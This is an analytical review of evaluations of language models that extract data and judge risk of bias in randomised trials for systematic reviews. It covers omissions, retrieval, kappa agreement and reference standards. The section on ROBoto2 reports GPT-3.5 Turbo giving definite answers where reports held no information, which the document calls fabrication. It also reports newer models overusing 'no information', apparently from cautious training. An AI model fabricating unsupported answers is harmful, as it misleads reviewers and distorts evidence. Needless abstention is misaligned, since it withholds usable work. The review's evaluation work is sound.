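All eight numbers the model supplied are right, so its precision is 100% and its hallucination rate is zero, but its recall is only 50%. Pooling all four trials gives a risk ratio of 0.84 (the average on the log scale), so the drug prevents about 16% of deaths. Pooling only trials A and B gives 0.70, which makes the drug seem to prevent 30%. The second estimate is wrong because the omissions were not random. The same may well happen in practice if trials report disappointing results less prominently.

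Omissions also leave gaps in sets of numbers that are useful only together. Most outcomes in the benchmark were continuous, and each continuous outcome needs six numbers per trial. At Gemini's best recall of 76%, the share of trials with all six would be about 19% (0.76⁶) if it missed values independently, and 76% if it always missed all six together. The real share is probably between the two.

A reviewer can check a wrong number against the passage or table it came from, but checking an omission means searching the whole article, often to confirm that the value is absent. A cell marked "not reported" at least shows what to look for. But the benchmark's basic prompt let the models create their own fields for outcomes, so an overlooked outcome might not even leave an empty cell.

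Ahuja and colleagues estimated how much extra work this takes in their prostate cancer tables. Their system flagged 15.6% of cells for review, mostly because two extraction programs disagreed. Correcting every error in those cells would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%. Also reviewing the cells that both programs had left empty would raise it to 98.0%, but the reviewer would then have to check 63.4% of the table.

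### Fewer inventions, more omissions

Filtering out doubtful values can cause more omissions. Ahuja and colleagues tried a version of their system that accepted a value only if a second reading of the cited page reproduced it. Of the values this rule removed, 53% were correct. The final version keeps values that fail this test and marks them for a person to check.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found a similar pattern between models, using papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinated or distorted statements in 75 answers, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano produced a few. But Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most and Gemini 2.5 Flash the least. With only 75 answers, the true rate of hallucinated or distorted statements could still be almost 5% for the models that produced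 none.

Better instructions can sometimes improve both precision and recall. With the customised prompts, Gemini found many more statistical results, and its precision on them rose from 91.1% to 95.2%. On study information, however, each model's precision fell by about 2.5 points.

### Do the scores support the three tiers?

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak propose three tiers of automation and set targets for each. The tiers are based on how hard the information is to extract and how much harm an error would do. The last column gives the result with the highest recall.

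| Tier | Information | Proposed human review | Target precision and recall | Highest-recall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "achievable now" | Study information | Optional, unless the model's confidence is low | 90% and 80% | 88.7% and 84.1% (Grok-3) |
| 2, "challenging but automatable" | Quality assessment | A person interprets vague or unclear reporting | 95% and 85% | 95.3% and 78.2% (Grok-3) |
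| 3, "human judgment essential" | Statistical results | A person verifies the main effect estimates | 95% and 90% | 95.2% and 76.0% (Gemini) |

All three results used customised prompts. No combination of model and strategy, including these three, met both of its targets across the 58 trials. The first tier came closest, and Gemini met its targets in two of the six meta-analyses, those on camel milk and bone.

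The case for the first tier also relies on figures that look too high. The paper states that basic prompts extracted study information with 72% to 85% recall and 78% to 98% precision, but its overall results for basic prompts are 52% to 75% recall and 77% to 91% precision.

The ranking is a reasonable guide to how much harm errors do, but a poor one to where they are likely. Study information had lower precision than quality assessment for every model, and with customised prompts 11% to 26% of the supplied values were wrong. Accepting them automatically would put those errors into the review, including errors in participants' characteristics and eligibility criteria, which reviewers use to decide whether trials are similar enough to combine. The proposed safeguard is the model's own confidence rating, but the paper does not test whether low ratings predict errors.

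The scores support human involvement in the third tier, but checking the estimates a model supplied would not reveal the 24% of results that the best model missed. In the second tier, the models only had to extract what a report stated about its methods, which is a different task from judging the risk of bias with RoB 2.

### Study characteristics in 2026

Newer systems generally score higher, but few evaluations give separate results for study characteristics in randomised trials. Ahuja and colleagues' figure of 91.7% is among the most relevant because all the articles were trial reports, although it covers results as well as characteristics. A language model, Claude Opus 5, did the scoring.

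Other 2026 evaluations used different kinds of study. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* tested 23 items, including some on past COVID-19 infection. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 91 articles about AI for brain scans. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* covered health economics and outcomes research. Vivekanantha and colleagues used eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people. Their figures below are for items that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got fully right.

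| Evaluation | Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Author, year, journal and design | 100% (32 of 32) |
| | Participant details | 81% (71 of 88) |
| *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* | Study design | 94.7% |
| | Demographics | 92.9% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* | Simple categories | 88.9% to 92.9% |
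| | Items needing judgement or several sections | 2.7% to 15.5% |
| *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* | Study characteristics | 62.8% |
| | Patient characteristics | 67.3% |

Much of the variation arises because the evaluations differ in what they count as a characteristic and how they score answers. Three of the four items behind the 100% were the author, year and journal, which a reviewer could copy from a reference list. The very low scores in the brain-scan study come from exact matching, which can reject a correct answer written in a different format. For ordinary facts about design and participants, the better results are roughly 80% to 95%, but the health economics figures show that a system can do much worse.

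The health economics evaluation is also an exception to the pattern of omissions. On average, 13.4% of its values were incorrect, 7.9% were missing and 5.3% were incomplete. A team that checked only the empty cells would have missed the incorrect values.

Perfect scores need careful interpretation. A trial by Ishikane and colleagues reported 100% extraction accuracy with OpenAI's o3 model. Challener and O'Horo (2026) object in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* that the model filled in only seven fields, such as the file name, theme, time and place. An abstract could easily supply all seven, and none was specifically for quantitative data.

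Commercial claims are hard to compare with these results. Elicit, a company that sells a research assistant, advertises 96% accuracy on methods, participants and interventions. It also cites a randomised trial in which its tool hallucinated 1.0% of 5,100 data points, which it says matches the rate of experienced human reviewers. A tool with a low hallucination rate can still leave out a lot, as in the four-trial example above, where the model hallucinated nothing but missed half the data.

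## GPT-3.5 Turbo and three other models answering risk-of-bias questions

Judging a trial's risk of bias takes more than finding what its report states about blinding. A reviewer also has to answer RoB 2's signalling questions, some of which the report doesn't address directly, and the tool's flowcharts turn the answers into a judgement. In November 2025, Chintalapati and colleagues published what appears to be the most detailed test of GPT-3.5 Turbo on these questions, which also covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but a wrong answer still affects the judgement in the same way because the flowcharts haven't changed.

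### From the PDF to a judgement

The system, ROBoto2, is a website to which a reviewer uploads a trial report as a PDF. One program splits the article into paragraphs and records their section headings. A second, a small language model, converts each paragraph into a list of numbers called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the signalling question, then ranks the paragraphs by cosine similarity:

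similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *p* is the paragraph's. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The website passes the three highest-ranked paragraphs to the model that answers the question.

The prompt also includes guidance on when to choose each answer. Chintalapati and colleagues extended RoB 2's guidance wherever it didn't cover all five answers, because models seemed to choose the described answers more often. The main tests were zero-shot. Replacing the guidance with worked examples made little difference, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score rose only from 0.58 to 0.60.

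The model returns an answer and a short rationale, and the reviewer can change both. Ordinary program code, not the language model, then applies the flowcharts to rate the trial, so a wrong rating must come from at least one wrong signalling answer.

One published example comes from a trial of a nasal spray in children with asthma. The question is whether the people giving the treatment knew who was receiving the drug. The top-ranked paragraph is the right one because it describes an independent pharmacy and an identical-looking placebo spray. The other two discuss asthma scores, not blinding.

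The prompt template has no place for the outcome under assessment, although RoB 2 applies to one result at a time and several questions refer to "this outcome". *RoBuster* (Dhrangadhariya, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 on ten physiotherapy trials with similarly general prompts, and the model often extracted text about outcomes other than the one the experts were assessing. The model agreed with the expert in only one of the ten trials on whether outcome assessors knew which treatment participants had received.

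### The human answers

Chintalapati and colleagues drew 521 reports from a collection of 2,334 reports on trials in children, published between 1991 and 2020. Five experienced reviewers assessed 245 of them by hand in Cochrane's spreadsheet. Two of the five assessed the other 276 in early 2024 using ROBoto2, where they could see GPT-3.5 Turbo's suggestions. The team compared the four models only against the 245 assessments done by hand, which avoids scoring a model against answers it may have influenced.

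The kappa of 0.40 between two annotators comes from a separate check on 20 papers. When they met afterwards, they found that one leaned towards "some concerns" or "high risk", while the other more often chose "low risk" if the available information seemed sufficient. They agreed on every answer after rereading the guidance. But a model scored against one annotator's answers from before that meeting could have lost points just for applying the other's threshold.

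### Scores, and a problem with the averages

The team scored "yes" and "probably yes" as one category, "no" and "probably no" as another, and "no information" as a third. They report a micro-averaged F1, which pools the answers before calculating precision and recall. If each question has one right category and the model gives one answer, the F1 equals the share of correct answers, because every wrong answer lowers precision and recall equally. The table shows the micro-average across all five domains.

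| Model | One passage | Three passages | Five passages | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The full paper was too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When given one passage, GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well as Claude, but adding more text made it slightly worse while helping the other models.

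These averages are hard to reconcile with the domain scores. Claude's micro-average of 0.71 is lower than all five of its domain scores, which range from 0.77 to 0.88, but an average over the same answers cannot be lower than the lowest domain score. Weighting the domain scores by the number of questions in each domain gives 0.83 for Claude with the full paper, and 0.73, 0.70 and 0.69 for GPT-3.5 Turbo with one, three and five passages. The paper's macro-average is the unweighted mean of the five domain scores, which is 0.82 for Claude. Chintalapati and colleagues don't explain what the micro-average covers.

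Their error counts support the lower figures. Averaged over all set-ups, the counts imply that Claude answered 61% of questions correctly and GPT-3.5 Turbo 50%. Humans answered "no" or "probably no" to about 45% of the questions in those counts, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored only about five percentage points below GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy falls with more passages in every version of the average, but it isn't clear whether Claude's best accuracy was 71% or 83%.

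### Differences between domains

| Domain | GPT-3.5 Turbo, one passage | GPT-3.5 Turbo, five passages | GPT-4o, full paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full paper | Llama 3.3, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Deviations from intended treatment | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
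| Selection of the reported result | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

All the models did well on the randomisation questions, and Chintalapati and colleagues point out that trial reports are more likely to state the answers to these. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same on them with one passage as with five. Its score dropped most in the last domain, selection of the reported result.

Dhrangadhariya notes that reviewers need the trial's registry entry as well as the report to judge that domain. The domain's first question is whether the researchers analysed the data according to a plan they had finalised before seeing the results. A model that answers "yes" from the report alone may be right, but often nothing in the text supports that answer.

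High scores on outcome measurement are less impressive than they look, because some of the questions usually have the same answer. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, say that for outcomes specified in advance, the answer to whether the measurement method was inappropriate will usually be "no" or "probably no". A model could answer that question correctly in most such cases without reading the report.

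When assessing missing data, a model can find the right passage and still give a different answer from the reviewer. In one of Dhrangadhariya's trials, GPT-3.5 and the expert both cited a sentence stating that researchers had randomised 104 people, of whom five withdrew and 99 continued. Asked whether data were available for nearly all participants, the model answered "yes" and the expert "no". The expert was using a local rule that at least 95% must have data, which the model's prompt did not include. But 99 of 104 is 95.2%, which meets the rule, so the expert's answer is doubtful unless more people dropped out later.

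### Answers where people found no information

The error counts also show how each model used "no information". As before, they are averages over all the set-ups for each model.

| Model | Share of human "no information" answers that the model matched | Share of the model's own "no information" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 42% |
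| GPT-4o | 68% | 37% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never abstained. Of about 92 questions to which people had answered "no information", it answered "no" to 46, "yes" to 44 and "no information" to only 2. This is the study's clearest evidence of fabrication. A few of the "yes" and "no" answers may be reasonable guesses of the kind RoB 2 allows, and the reviewers may have overlooked an occasional sentence, but neither seems likely to explain 90 such answers.

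GPT-4o had the opposite problem. It recognised about two thirds of the cases with no information, but it also answered "no information" to many questions that people had been able to answer. Chintalapati and colleagues suggest that safety training made the newer models more cautious, though they did not test this.

They treat confusing "no information" with a definite answer as a milder error than confusing "yes" with "no". That is too lenient on an unsupported "yes", because a reviewer has no obvious reason to check it against the report, just as with a fabricated number.

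GPT-3.5's reluctance to abstain probably depends on the set-up. In Dhrangadhariya's test, the model found no information in nine of ten trials when asked whether missing data could depend on the outcome's true value. It could answer in its own words, and the researchers counted a statement that the report lacked the details as "no information". In ROBoto2, the model had to choose that label itself to abstain.

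### What the search step missed

Reviewers had copied a supporting passage for only 442 of the 4,403 questions they answered by hand. Chintalapati and colleagues used these passages to test the search step. They measured how often the retrieved paragraphs included the one the reviewer had marked, for ROBoto2's method and for BM25, an older method that matches words instead of meanings.

| Paragraphs retrieved | ROBoto2's method | BM25 |
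|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 45.5% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 53.3% |

With the website's default of three paragraphs, the model therefore lacked the marked passage more than half the time. It must have given some wrong answers because it never received the relevant text. In those cases, "no information" can accurately describe the supplied paragraphs but be wrong about the trial report. A definite answer can also be right about the trial even if nothing in those paragraphs supports it.

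Dhrangadhariya gives an example of the second problem. GPT-3.5 answered that one trial's allocation sequence was random, but supported this with an irrelevant passage that did not mention the randomisation method. Scoring only the "yes" answer would not have revealed this error.

The 45.5% probably understates how often the model had useful text, because reviewers marked at most one passage per question, and an article may describe blinding in both the abstract and the methods. The 442 questions are also unrepresentative, since 197 concern randomisation and only 11 concern selection of the reported result.

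Better retrieval would not have fixed every error. When the researchers gave the models the marked passage directly, GPT-3.5 Turbo's micro-average on those 442 questions was 0.61 and Claude's was 0.66. As the number of retrieved passages rose from one to five, the chance of including the marked one nearly doubled, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell. The unmarked passages, which made up at least four of the five, may have interfered with its answers.

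### How one wrong answer changes the rating

Whether a wrong answer matters depends on where it falls in the flowchart. In an invented trial of a migraine drug, children rate their own pain. The report states that the placebo looked identical and the children didn't know which they were taking. When participants report an outcome themselves, RoB 2 treats them as the outcome assessors.

The first two questions in the measurement domain are whether the method was inappropriate and whether it could have differed between the groups. The answer to both is "no". The third question is whether the assessors knew which treatment participants had received. The right answer is also "no", which ends the questions, and the domain is rated as having a low risk of bias.

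If the search step misses the paragraph on blinding and the model answers "no information", RoB 2 requires a fourth question, whether knowing the treatment could have influenced the assessment, and possibly a fifth, whether it probably did. Higgins and colleagues' mapping gives these results. The last column assumes that the other four domains are at low risk.

| Did assessors know? | Could it have influenced them? | Did it probably influence them? | Domain | Overall |
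|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not asked | Not asked | Low | Low |
| No information | No | Not asked | Low | Low |
| No information | Yes | Probably no | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| No information | Yes | No information | High | High |

The second row would suit a trial measuring deaths, where the same mistake does no harm because knowing the treatment is unlikely to affect whether someone records a death. For children's pain ratings, the fourth answer should be "yes", and the risk-of-bias rating then depends on the fifth. A careful reviewer would make a judgement there, but a model that found nothing relevant and answered "no information" again would put the whole result at high risk of bias, even though the report described the blinding properly.

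The effect of a "no information" answer also varies between questions. In the randomisation domain, answering "no information" on whether the sequence was random does not raise the risk rating, provided that the investigators concealed the sequence and the groups look balanced. The same answer on whether the sequence was concealed raises the domain to "some concerns", or to "high" if differences between the groups suggest a problem.

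When GPT-3.5 Turbo answers a question that the report doesn't address, the error can move the rating in either direction. If a report doesn't describe allocation concealment but is otherwise sound, the correct rating for the domain is "some concerns". An unsupported "yes" to the concealment question lowers the rating to "low risk", which hides the gap in the report, while an unsupported "no" raises it to "high risk" regardless of the answers to the other two questions.

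The overall rating is usually the worst of the five domain ratings, so a single false "high" can make it wrong. RoB 2 also lets the reviewer decide whether "some concerns" in several domains amount to "high risk" overall. The reviewer may override any rating the flowcharts propose, but a fully automatic system has no reviewer to do this.

### 101 trials at high risk, or 47

Of the 276 trials assessed with ROBoto2, 101 (37%) were rated at high risk of bias based on the model's answers alone, compared with 47 (17%) in the annotators' final ratings. Chintalapati and colleagues conclude that the models can't replace human judgement and recommend keeping a person involved.

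The model must have rated at least 54 trials as high risk that the annotators did not. A small error rate in each domain could produce about that many. If the model wrongly rated a domain "high" 5% of the time, independently across the five domains, it would wrongly rate about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) of the remaining 229 trials as high risk, or about 52 trials.

Chintalapati and colleagues attribute the excess to cautious answers, especially the overuse of "no information", which accumulate through the flowcharts. This explanation fits GPT-4o much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model the annotators used, because GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never answered "no information". Wrong definite answers, such as a "no" on concealment that the report doesn't support, are a more likely cause. The paper doesn't break the 101 trials down by domain, so this remains a guess.

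It is also unclear whether the model was too strict. The full dataset has 156 trials at high risk. If that total uses the annotators' final ratings for the assisted set, the other 109 come from the 245 trials assessed by hand, a rate of 44%. By that rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo was a little more lenient than people working alone, and the annotators who used ROBoto2 were far more lenient than either. But the two sets of trials may have differed in quality, and the two annotators who used ROBoto2 may have had lower standards than the full group of five.

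### What the annotators changed

Annotators replaced 42.4% of the model's answers and 28.7% of its rationales.

| Domain | Answers replaced | Rationales replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 50.8% | 43.9% |
| Deviations from intended treatment | 40.8% | 22.5% |
| Missing outcome data | 34.8% | 25.5% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| Selection of the reported result | 51.8% | 36.5% |

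The rate for randomisation is surprising, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.82 in that domain against the manual assessments. One possible reason is that the scores treat "yes" and "probably yes" as the same answer, whereas the rate may include changes from one to the other as replacements.

Annotators replaced 1,930 answers but only 1,308 rationales, so in at least 622 cases they changed the answer and kept the model's rationale. Some of those rationales may have summarized the passage accurately, but others may now support an answer that the annotator rejected, and a later reader of the assessment would have trouble telling them apart.

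Annotators also added paragraphs of their own for 356 questions, which is further evidence that the search step missed useful text. They voted on only 615 of the 3,370 retrieved passages. Of those votes, 78% were favourable, but annotators may not have voted on irrelevant passages.

A manual assessment takes a trained reviewer at least 30 minutes per report. The annotators said that ROBoto2 saved them time and that they used that time to find and judge evidence, but the researchers did not measure the time saved or any gain in quality.

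Chintalapati and colleagues caution that seeing a model's answer may have swayed the annotators. The annotators kept 57.6% of the answers, but this figure isn't an accuracy rate, since it may include answers they accepted only because the model suggested them. To separate these from answers they would have reached anyway, reviewers would have to assess the same trials with and without the suggestions, which the study did not do.

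## Model judgements of bias compared with human judgements

In October 2023, Anthropic's Claude gave the same risk-of-bias ratings as a panel of experts 89.5% of the time. Four months later, apparently using the same version of the model, another team found that Claude agreed with human reviewers on the overall rating of only 41% of trials. Results from other tests differ almost as much, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether reviewers can use such models. The tests differed in the assessment tool, the prompt, the mix of trials, the documents supplied and the people whose ratings counted as correct. The choice of human ratings seems to explain more of the gap than the prompt wording does. Several of the accuracy figures are also lower than a program would get by giving every trial the same rating.

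### Tests with poor agreement

Šuster, Baldwin and Verspoor (2024), in *Automating risk-of-bias assessment with generative AI*, tested ChatGPT, another general model and two medical models on about 6,000 RoB 2 judgements from 218 studies. They published the full results as *Zero- and few-shot prompting of generative large language models provides weak assessment* (2024). RoB 2 is too recent to have produced much training data, so they wanted to know whether models that need none could do the job. Each model received text from the trial report's methods section and had to separate low risk from the two higher ratings. F1 was about 0.5, with little difference between models, domains or prompting methods. With 71% of the human judgements at low risk, flipping a coin would score about 0.48 on average across the two categories. (A later study of OpenAI's o3 model, by Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues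 (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, cites scores as low as 0.10 to 0.20 from the full paper.)

The models also did poorly with Cochrane's older tool. F1 ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, compared with about 0.7 for RobotReviewer, a program trained specifically on risk-of-bias assessments. Adding worked examples to the prompt made little difference, but further training on the task raised F1 by about 0.2.

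*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 2's ratings with those of Cochrane authors for 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. Claude received the article, the outcome to assess and a condensed protocol or registry entry if one existed. The prompt included detailed instructions from the RoB 2 guidance but did not name the tool, in case the model had memorised the published ratings. Claude agreed with the Cochrane authors on 41% of overall ratings, with a kappa of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.38). Kappa for individual domains ranged from 0.10 for selection of the reported result to 0.31 for missing data. Claude rated most domains at low risk and rarely rated any at high risk.

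GPT-4 did no better at matching human judgements in a 2023 test by Pitre and colleagues, cited by Eisele-Metzger and colleagues. Across 157 trials from 34 Cochrane reviews, kappa for the overall RoB 2 rating was 0.16.

### Tests with good agreement

The 89.5% figure comes from Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*. They tested ChatGPT and Claude on 30 trials, using a version of the older tool modified by the CLARITY group at McMaster University. It has ten items, and five of them cover the blinding of different groups, such as patients and data analysts. The answers range from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", with no "unclear" option, and the researchers merged them into low and high risk for scoring.

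The prompt included examples and expert-set criteria for every item. For instance, the models were to answer "probably no" if the report gave no details of how researchers generated the random sequence. The team revised the prompt on five pilot trials until the output consistently matched the ratings of the three experts who had set the criteria. ChatGPT then got 84.5% of ratings right and Claude 89.5%. Each model assessed every trial twice. ChatGPT's two sets of ratings agreed 84.0% of the time, and Claude's agreed 87.3% of the time.

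Both models averaged 93% accuracy on the five blinding items. On the other five, ChatGPT averaged 76% and Claude 86%. Claude got all ten items right in 40% of its assessments, and ChatGPT in 23%. Lai and colleagues did not score an overall rating, which can be wrong because of an error in a single domain. An accuracy of almost 90% per item is therefore less impressive than it first appears when compared with an overall agreement of 41%.

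Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, used a similar method to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RoB 2 assessments of 40 trials from Cochrane reviews. The assessments concerned the effect of being assigned to a treatment in half of the trials and the effect of adhering to it in the other half. They scored the model against the published Cochrane ratings and against a consensus of their own three reviewers.

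| Rating | Accuracy against Cochrane | Accuracy against the study's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average across domains | 65.2% | 74.2% |
| Overall, effect of assignment | 57.5% | 65% |
| Overall, effect of adherence | 70% | 70% |

(Another table in the paper reverses the two figures for assignment.)

Claude did better on the signalling questions, averaging 83.2% accuracy after the team excluded two questions with too few answers to score. Its two runs agreed 85.2% of the time. It took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 minutes for a reviewer.

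Claude made some of its errors when applying the flowcharts. Huang and colleagues also derived ratings by running Claude's signalling answers through RoB 2's algorithm, as Chintalapati and colleagues did in ROBoto2. In the adherence trials, this raised accuracy against the study's reviewers from 55% to 95% for deviations from the intended treatment, and from 70% to 90% for the overall rating. Accuracy in most other domains changed little. Ordinary program code can run the algorithm, so these gains do not require a better model.

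### Consistency between runs

As with extracted numbers, a model that gives the same ratings each time may be repeating the same mistakes. For example, a program that rated every trial at low risk of bias would be perfectly consistent, whatever the trials' actual risk.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) ran OpenAI's o3-mini-high twice on 29 trials from Cochrane reviews. For the randomisation domain, kappa between the two runs was 0.86, which is usually labelled almost perfect agreement. But each run got 11 of the 29 ratings wrong, so most of the errors must have been the same in both runs.

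Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tested whether stable answers are more accurate. Claude 2 gave the same ratings on all three runs for 68 trials and varied on the other 32. Agreement with Cochrane was about the same in both groups. For the overall rating, kappa was 0.32 in the trials where Claude varied and 0.22 across all 100. A reviewer could not have used stability to decide which ratings to trust. Disagreement between runs is more useful, since at least one of the answers must be wrong.

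### The assessment tool

RoB 2 could be harder for models than the older tool because of its signalling questions and flowcharts. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (2026), Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues tested four models on both tools between March and May 2025, using a prompt adapted from Lai and colleagues.

| Model | Kappa with humans, older tool | Kappa with humans, RoB 2 | Kappa between runs, older tool | Kappa between runs, RoB 2 |
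|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Every model agreed more closely with human raters on the older tool than on RoB 2. But the two tools were tested on different trials: 100 from ten Cochrane reviews for the older tool, and 100 from six meta-analyses in leading medical journals for RoB 2. The trials, the human raters or the tool could each have caused the difference.

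Agreement can also be low with the older tool. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o apply it to the methods sections of 75 trials from different Cochrane reviews. GPT-4o agreed with the Cochrane reviewers on 50.7% of overall ratings, with a kappa of 0.22, the same as Claude 2's on RoB 2. For randomisation alone, agreement was 78.7%.

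ROBUST-RCT is a newer tool designed to be simpler than RoB 2. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ROBUST-RCT ratings with the consensus of three medical students and found agreement of 0.46 to 0.69. These values are much higher than those for RoB 2, but the study had only nine trials and used a different statistic, Gwet's AC2, which tends to be higher than kappa when most ratings fall in one category. Nyrhi and colleagues calculated both statistics for the same RoB 2 ratings and got 0.51 to 0.55 for AC2 and 0.27 to 0.39 for kappa.

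### The wording of the prompt

If detailed prompts explained the good results, adding detail should improve the poor ones. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried this on the same 100 trials.

| Model and prompt | Overall agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, main prompt with detailed guidance | 41% | 0.22 |
| Claude 2, guidance plus step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 0.28 |
| Claude 2, minimal prompt | 47% | 0.19 |
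| Claude 3 Opus, guidance plus step-by-step reasoning | 45% | 0.19 |

The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and neither more guidance nor the newer model brought agreement close to 89.5%. In the 2023 test of GPT-4, three prompts ranging from minimal to extensive gave kappas between 0.11 and 0.17. Rose and colleagues found that simple prompts worked better for GPT-4o than prompts that reproduced the RoB 2 flowcharts.

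The prompt from Lai and colleagues also performed much worse in other studies. Nyrhi and colleagues adapted it for newer models and got only fair agreement on the older risk-of-bias tool. Gandhi and colleagues built on it for RoB 2, as did Lai, Lin and Liu, and both teams had modest results. All three teams compared the models' ratings with those of people who had not written the prompt's criteria.

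### Whose ratings count as correct

In the study by Lai and colleagues, the three experts who set the criteria also rated the trials, so the models received the same rules that produced the reference standard. This is a fair test of whether a model can follow a review team's own rules, which a team could reasonably write into its prompt. It doesn't show how well the model would match reviewers who applied other rules.

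Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence because they scored the same output against two sets of human ratings. The last column below shows how often those two sets agreed with each other.

| Domain | Claude and Cochrane | Claude and the study's reviewers | Cochrane and the study's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Missing outcome data | 70% | 83.8% | 85% |
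| Measurement of the outcome | 67.5% | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Selection of the reported result | 73.8% | 93.8% | 77.5% |

Claude's accuracy on selection of the reported result differed by 20 percentage points depending on whether it was measured against Cochrane's judgements or those of the study's reviewers. On outcome measurement, Claude agreed with Cochrane as often as the reviewers did. The reviewers and the Cochrane authors applied different rules when judging bias. When patients knew their treatment and reported their own outcomes, the reviewers held that this knowledge could influence the result, while some Cochrane authors answered "no" because a separate assessor was blinded. Some Cochrane authors also assumed that an experienced trials network had concealed the allocation, even when the report didn't mention concealment.

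The test of o3 by Gandhi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took one trial from each of 50 published meta-analyses and had a panel of three reviewers rate its risk of bias without seeing the published ratings. For the overall rating, o3's kappa was 0.23 with the panel's ratings and 0.14 with the published ones. The kappa between the panel's ratings and the published ones was only 0.36.

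Human disagreement limits how high a model's score can go, but it doesn't mean the models perform as well as people. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues note that Claude's score of 0.22 is higher than the 0.16 that four human raters reached in the study by Minozzi and colleagues. The comparison is weak because the two teams rated different trials and used different measures. Claude's score is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when one rater chooses "low" and the other "some concerns", while the human score is Fleiss' kappa.

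### The mix of low-risk and high-risk trials

When most trials in a test have the same rating, a model can score well without telling good trials from bad ones. Readers can use the published counts to calculate the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common rating.

| Test | Ratings scored | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, Claude | Ten items, low or high | 89.5% | About 70% |
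| Lai, Lin and Liu, o3-mini-high | Five domains, low or not low | 73.1% and 75.9% | 78.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Overall, assignment | 65% | 75% |
| Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Overall, adherence | 70% | 100% |
| Gandhi and colleagues, o3 | Overall | 46% | 48% |
| Rose and colleagues, GPT-4o | Overall | 50.7% | 70.7% |

(The figures for Huang and colleagues and for Gandhi and colleagues use each study's own reviewers as the reference. The first row assumes the most common rating for each item.)

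Only Claude's score in the first row beats the constant answer. The reviewers rated all 20 adherence trials at high risk, mainly because the reports contained so little about adherence, so any lower rating was an error. A constant answer is useless to a reviewer and has a kappa of zero, whereas most of the models had kappas somewhat above zero. But the accuracy figures alone can't support Huang and colleagues' claim of "commendable accuracy", or the view of Lai, Lin and Liu that their model was largely comparable to Cochrane authors.

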